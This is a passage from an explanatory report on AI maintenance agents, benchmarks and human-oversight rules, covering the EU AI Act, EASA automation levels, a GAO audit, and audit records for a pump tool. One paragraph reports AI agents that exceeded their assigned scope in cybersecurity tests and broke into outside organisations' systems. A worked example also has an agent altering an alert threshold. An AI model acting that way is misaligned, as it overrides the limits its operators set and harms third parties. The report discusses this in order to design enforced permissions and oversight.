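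A match between the model's prediction and the crew's action would not prove that the work was necessary. If a crew has replaced healthy bearings every spring, a model that learns from the crew's records will predict another needless replacement, and that prediction will count as a success. Such a model could help a storeroom decide which parts to stock, but its success is little reason to let an agent order the repair.

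Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes maintenance difficult. In a simulated plant, sensors don't work loose during the test, production managers don't refuse to stop the line, and bad work orders have no real consequences. *AssetOpsBench* starts from a question that has already been stated, whereas the engineer who looked at G-WNSR's graph first had to decide that there was a question to ask. Newer tests such as *PHMForge* (2026), on forecasting the condition of equipment, and *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), which describes its benchmark as deployment-style, may cover more of these difficulties, but only a trial in the plant itself can cover them all.

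A buyer should also be wary of a product that tops a public ranking. Users have submitted more than 500 agents to the *AssetOpsBench* platform. If 500 agents all had a true success rate of 65% and each answered 139 questions, the highest score would probably be about 77% by chance alone.

### Why ability is not permission

An agent's ability to do a task correctly is separate from the plant's permission to do it without asking. A skilled contractor may know exactly how to shut down a chemical process but have no right to touch the controls, and a manager would not grant that right based on an exam mark alone.

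A success rate counts every error equally, whatever it costs. Suppose an agent gets 99 of 100 tasks right. If its one mistake is to order a repair for a healthy pump, the plant loses 2,000 euros. If the mistake is to change the alert threshold so that the tool flags only 6 of the 10 failing pumps and 3% of the healthy ones, the monthly cost in the earlier model rises from 65,550 to about 142,700 euros and stays there until somebody notices. The crew might welcome the change because they would receive about 36 alerts a month instead of 58.

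Rare, serious errors are also difficult to rule out by testing. An agent that made no harmful mistakes in all 467 scenarios could still make one in up to about 0.6% of cases, at the 95% confidence level. If it handled the example plant's 700 or so alerts a year, that rate would mean up to four or five harmful actions annually. The calculation assumes that the plant's alerts resemble the test scenarios, which favors the agent.

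Having a planner approve each order does not fully solve this. At a 65% success rate, about 20 of 58 draft orders a month would be wrong, and the planner would soon learn to check them all. At 99%, a wrong draft would turn up roughly every seven weeks, so the planner would have much less to correct but might also stop checking. As the agent improves, the plant therefore needs to check the few actions that could do serious harm more deliberately, even as it relaxes its checks on the rest.

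Tests of ability also assume that the agent attempts only the task it was given. In 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and an Anthropic disclosure reported by Anadolu Agency described AI agents that went beyond their assigned scope during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of outside organisations. These incidents show that a more able agent does not necessarily stay within its limits, though they did not involve maintenance and do not show how often a maintenance agent would overstep.

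A written instruction such as "do not change thresholds" is therefore a weak safeguard for a plant. The work-order and control systems can enforce the limit instead. If an agent's account can only read sensor data and save draft orders, the agent cannot use that account to issue orders or change settings, even if it reasons badly. The plant can then add permissions one action at a time and keep a log that engineers review and the agent cannot edit.

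## Rules and audits of human oversight

A restricted account limits what an AI agent can do, but someone still has to check its draft orders and stop it when it goes wrong. Human oversight means the people, powers, information and time assigned to that work. From December 2027, European Union law will require it for some maintenance tools. The law does little to help plants find out whether their overseers catch errors, and critics argue that overseers often can't catch them.

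### What EU law asks of suppliers and plants

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. It divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Providers have to design for oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, they must enable the people assigned to oversee a system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

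- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- Remain aware of automation bias
- Interpret the output correctly
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

A provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider of the pump tool might show the plausible range around each estimate of remaining life, add a button that cancels a repair order, and tell the plant to check all alerts by hand during start-up. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, so the plant can decide whether a repair order needs a second signature.

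An engineer's power to override a tool does not help when the tool misses a failing bearing, because there is no recommendation to reject. The engineer also needs the right to order an inspection without an alert. If an engineer switches off software that only sends alerts, the pumps keep running with nobody watching them. The plant reaches a safe state only when its crew resumes manual inspections, so it has to keep the staff and vibration meters needed for them.

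The requirement on automation bias is weak because it covers awareness, not results. Earlier research found that training and instructions did not reliably prevent the bias, so a warning in the manual may change little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for reducing the bias is split asymmetrically. Article 14 places the awareness duty on providers, but deployers decide how many orders a planner must review in an hour.

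Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. They must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative. A plant with a badly fitted vibration sensor could fail to meet the data requirement even if the supplier's model is excellent.

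If deployers have reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of alerts per person. If a planner had to approve 200 orders in an hour, a regulator or court would have to decide whether the plant had given the planner the necessary support.

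Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months is short for maintenance, because a plant with 50 pumps and six failures a year would have logs covering only about three failures. A similar limit left Harris and Yellen with little data from before the truck fleet had its tool. Automatic logs may also omit an engineer's reason for refusing a recommendation.

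### When a maintenance tool counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a tool can become high-risk. The first applies to AI that is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an independent body to assess the product. These laws cover products such as lifts, machinery and pressure equipment. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating.

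For most maintenance tools, the answer therefore depends on what "safety component" means. The 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), clarified that AI is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for matters unrelated to safety, such as efficiency or convenience, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

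The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats detecting worn parts as a safety function if leaving them in place could physically harm people or property. The supplier's instructions and sales materials help determine a tool's intended purpose, so a supplier that advertises accident prevention will find it hard to claim that its tool only saves money.

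Software that schedules technicians' visits to office lifts to reduce travel and avoid busy hours is not high-risk if its mistakes never delay a safety inspection. A mistake then only means that a technician arrives at an inconvenient moment.

If the supplier adds sensors to the lift's brake, promises to detect dangerous wear, and lets the software postpone inspections when the brake seems healthy, the software has a safety function. Lifts need independent assessment, so the software is probably high-risk if it is part of the lift, even as an add-on or a remote service. A good record of efficiency would not change that. In the Commission's lift example, software that controls door closing and detects obstacles is a safety component even if its supplier intended only efficient operation, because a malfunction could injure someone.

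An electricity utility might use AI to monitor a transformer and disconnect it before overheating causes a fire. The tool is meant to prevent harm and operates in a listed sector, so it is probably high-risk whether or not the transformer needs independent assessment. Article 6 exempts some systems listed in Annex III that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A supplier that relies on an exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The European Commission allows no exemption in its draft examples for AI that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres, and the transformer tool seems very similar. Software that only forecasts when the utility should buy spare cables would probably fall outside the rules.

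| Tool | Safety component? | Probably high-risk? | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler for visits to office lifts | No | No | – |
| Brake-wear monitor that is part of a lift | Yes | Yes, as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor that disconnects an overheating transformer | Yes | Yes, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Cooling-pump tool in a chemical plant | Depends on what a failure could do | Usually not | – |

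The pump tool shows that the legal category does not reliably indicate how dangerous a tool is. Chemical production is not on the Annex III list of infrastructure, and an ordinary pump rarely needs independent assessment, so the tool could fall outside the high-risk duties even if a missed failure might overheat the process and injure someone. A pump built for explosive atmospheres might be treated differently. The 2026 amendment also changed the EU's machinery law, which suppliers of AI for machines need to check.

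These classifications are interpretations rather than official rulings. The Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation in May 2026, before the amendment took effect, and the final version may differ. The draft is also unclear about whether "harm to property" includes a pump failure that damages only the pump. If it does, many ordinary maintenance tools would count as safety components, though they would still need to meet the other conditions.

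The amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date.

A plant can also take on a provider's duties by changing what a tool is for. A plant that bought the lift scheduler and began using it to decide whether brakes were safe could become the legal provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Act, the original supplier would have to share technical documentation and known failure modes, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out any change to a high-risk use. Plants should look for such a clause before they repurpose a tool.

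The amended Act requires providers and deployers of any AI system, including ordinary tools, to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but it does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

### Aviation's scale from assistance to advanced automation

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply directly to AI in aircraft, which aviation law covers instead. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes its own scale for such systems in its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. The table applies this scale to the pump.

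| EASA level | What a similar pump tool might do | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Show the vibration trend and likely fault | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Recommend a repair | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Issue orders as the planner directs, while the planner monitors | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Work out and adjust the repair schedule with the planner, who supervises | Partial |
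| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Stop pumps by itself and call an operator when it needs help | Limited |
| 3B, unsupervised advanced automation | Stop pumps with nobody supervising | None |

EASA expects different things of the person at each level. Someone who receives assistance needs explanations clear enough to use in the job. Someone who teams with the AI must also be able to monitor its actions and take over. At level 3A, the person no longer follows every decision, so safety depends on the system detecting when it needs human help. The tool that missed G-WNSR's failing bearing on its main screen would have been poorly suited to level 3A.

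EASA's scale, like the older ten-level scale, describes formal authority, so an engineer who signs every recommendation without reading it still counts as having full authority at level 1B.

The levels began as guidance, not binding rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI that covered assistance and teaming but not advanced automation. It took comments until February 2026. The EU's July 2026 amendment also changed the main aviation safety regulation. A company using the scale in late 2026 should check whether EASA has adopted a final text, because the consultation did not make the proposal binding.

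### What US auditors found in the military

Rules can also go unused for years. The US Defense Department first told the military services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the services had made limited progress. The department was spending nearly $90 billion a year to maintain weapon systems, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022).

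The services had acquired much of the equipment for predictive maintenance. The Army had fitted all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters with the technology, and at least 65% of its Chinooks with sensors. Yet it did not regularly use forecasts to replace parts or postpone scheduled work on any of its aircraft, and some officials still considered the method somewhat experimental. The Air Force was introducing it for a small number of components, and the Marine Corps had begun a pilot with 20 vehicles. The Navy had tested how a crew responded to the software's prompts on only one ship, the USS Mason.

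The Army had split responsibility among three lead bodies, but its officials told GAO that these lacked the authority and staff to coordinate the work. Supply practices were also an obstacle. The services had only begun to let units order parts ahead of need, and a forecast is much less useful to a mechanic who cannot order a part until the old one fails.

The military services generally had no measures for judging the results of predictive maintenance. Officials described cases in which it may have prevented accidents on the Apache and the F/A-18 fighter, but acknowledged that their examples came from limited experience.

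GAO made the same four recommendations for each of the four services, 16 in all. GAO said each service should put one body in charge with enough authority and resources, write an implementation plan with milestones, set measurable goals, and monitor and report results. The Navy only partly agreed with the recommendation for a full plan because it did not consider every weapon system suitable.

By May 2024, GAO had confirmed action on two of the 16 recommendations, both by the Army, which had named a lead office and approved a plan. The Army's recommendations on goals and monitoring remained open, and it expected progress on them in 2027. The Navy, the Marine Corps and the Air Force each had all four recommendations open. Those updates are more than two years old, and GAO has probably closed some of the 14 since.

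The audit is strong evidence about adoption and management, but weak evidence that wider adoption would save money. GAO repeated industry claims that predictive maintenance saves $2,000 to $12,500 per truck per year. Harris and Yellen estimated savings of $240 to $480 for engine repairs. The two ranges cover different fleets and kinds of repair, but the lowest industry claim is more than four times Harris and Yellen's highest estimate. The Navy's reluctance to plan for every system was therefore reasonable, provided it measured results on the systems it chose.

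### Green's case against oversight rules

Measuring results is also central to a dispute about whether human oversight works. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned decisions made solely by an algorithm, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement.

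Green argues that policies requiring human oversight protect the public only if officials can recognise when the algorithm is wrong and correct it without adding worse errors. Research suggests that people do this badly, so the policies give little protection while making a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. When the algorithm causes harm, its vendor and the agency that bought it can blame the official who was supposed to prevent it.

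He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify that use and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review the case, and the agency should need approval before going ahead.

Evidence from other fields supports his premise. For example, people in the experiments accepted wrong advice they could have checked, and the two licensed engineers dismissed G-WNSR's high reading as a software fault.

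The opposing view is that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly, and that they can test whether it works. Sterz and colleagues (2024) say in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs enough power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A planner with 18 seconds per order has no time to look at the evidence, and so lacks at least the access to information.

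Field experiments give this reply some support. The car-parts merchants' overrides helped with new parts, and vending workers who were allowed only two overrides per machine did no detectable harm to sales. Both results suggest that good rules can direct human judgement to the cases where it is useful, though neither company was supervising dangerous equipment.

Green studied government decisions about people, such as those made by courts and welfare agencies. An official cannot measure whether a defendant will commit another crime the way a technician can measure a bearing's vibration. His argument applies most strongly to a planner who sees only the tool's screen, and less to a technician who takes an independent reading.

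The two sides agree more than they seem to, since both want evidence that the overseer can do the job. They disagree about what should happen without it. Green holds that the organisation should not use the tool in that role, even if it promises to supervise it carefully. This is the safer default for decisions that could injure someone. For cheap pumps, a plant could reasonably start using the tool to choose which ones to inspect and gather the evidence as it goes.

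Testing whether an engineer can catch unsound recommendations takes more cases than managers might expect. Suppose a plant shows an engineer old recommendations with known outcomes, 12 of them unsound, and the engineer rejects 9 of the 12. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unsound recommendations the engineer would catch runs from 43% to 95%. If the engineer rejected 45 of 60, the interval would run from 62% to 85%. The test must also include sound recommendations, because otherwise an engineer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

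### Who answers for an approved recommendation

Suppose a planner approves a maintenance tool's order to open a healthy pump. The crew introduces a fault, and the pump later bursts and injures someone. The planner is the obvious person to blame because their name is on the order. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

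A planner's signature on an order proves only that the planner approved it. Whether the planner could have caught a mistake depends partly on what other people did. The supplier may have failed to disclose that the model was unreliable for this type of pump. An engineer may have set the threshold too low, and a manager may have given one planner 200 orders to approve in an hour. All of them should have to explain their decisions.

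A planner who had ten minutes, the power to refuse and a technician's reading on the desk showing the equipment was normal should still have questioned the order. The plant can tell whether a planner had that chance only if it recorded what the planner saw and how much other work was waiting.

Accident investigators already look beyond the last person who signed off the work. For example, they examined G-WNSR's misleading display. The AI Act does not specify who must pay compensation. Its Article 26 leaves a deployer's other legal obligations in place, and these vary between countries.

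### A record that an auditor could inspect

The table combines the legal duties, the audit's findings and the evidence on overrides into a record for one tool. It is not a legal checklist, because a plant could complete every row and still break the law, for example by failing to inform its workers.

| Entry | Example for the cooling-water pump | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision owner | The reliability engineer decides, and a named deputy covers nights | Whether both had the training, time and power to refuse |
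| Permitted actions | The tool may order a bearing but may not stop the pump or change a threshold | Whether the software account's actual permissions match |
| Override log | The engineer rejected a repair because a valve was half closed and a handheld reading was normal | Whether the reason was specific, and what later happened to the pump |
| Sample of approvals | A second engineer judged 20 approved orders without seeing the tool's reasoning | How many were unsound, and what evidence the first engineer had used |
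| Missed-failure review | A bearing seized without an alert because a sensor had come loose | Whether someone fixed the cause and checked similar pumps |
| Changes to the tool | The supplier updated the model on 3 March | Who approved the update and who tested it on the plant's own data |
| Conditions for changing authority | Limits for widening and withdrawing each permission | Whether the plant set the limits in advance and acted on them |

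An override log alone would be misleading, because engineers would have to justify every refusal but never an approval. Recording a sample of approvals corrects this. It also partly protects a planner who had no time to check, since the record shows the workload.

Missed failures need a separate review because they leave no alert in the log. In the earlier example, inspecting 100 randomly chosen pumps without alerts each month would cost 30,000 euros and find a failing pump about once every nine months. Starting the review from actual breakdowns is much cheaper. The tool normally misses about one failure a month. If someone changed its threshold so that it caught only 6 failing pumps in 10, it would miss about four. At the normal threshold, four or more misses would occur in only about 2% of months, so one month with that many would justify checking the settings. A plant should review dangerous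 equipment after one miss.

Each action should have its own conditions for changing the tool's authority. In the earlier example, letting the tool order bearings automatically pays if more than 4.8% of flagged pumps are failing. The plant could grant this permission once technicians have found faults in at least 20 of the last 200 flagged pumps, and withdraw it if the number falls below 10. The gap between the two limits keeps the permission from switching on and off with every small change.

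If the company then bought the better pumps described earlier, fewer than 2% of alerts would be true. The count would fall below 10 after about three months, and by then the needless orders would have cost the plant roughly 5,000 euros more than the useful ones saved. That delay is acceptable for bearings that the plant can return, but it would be far too long if the tool could open or stop pumps. The plant should therefore suspend permission for those actions as soon as it installs new equipment or the supplier updates the model, and restore it only after new tests.

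A plant should keep these records until it has seen enough failures to judge the tool, even if that takes much longer than the Act requires. Managers should avoid using the override log mainly to discipline staff. Engineers who expect punishment for a wrong refusal may approve doubtful repairs. The log would then show fewer overrides while oversight was getting worse.
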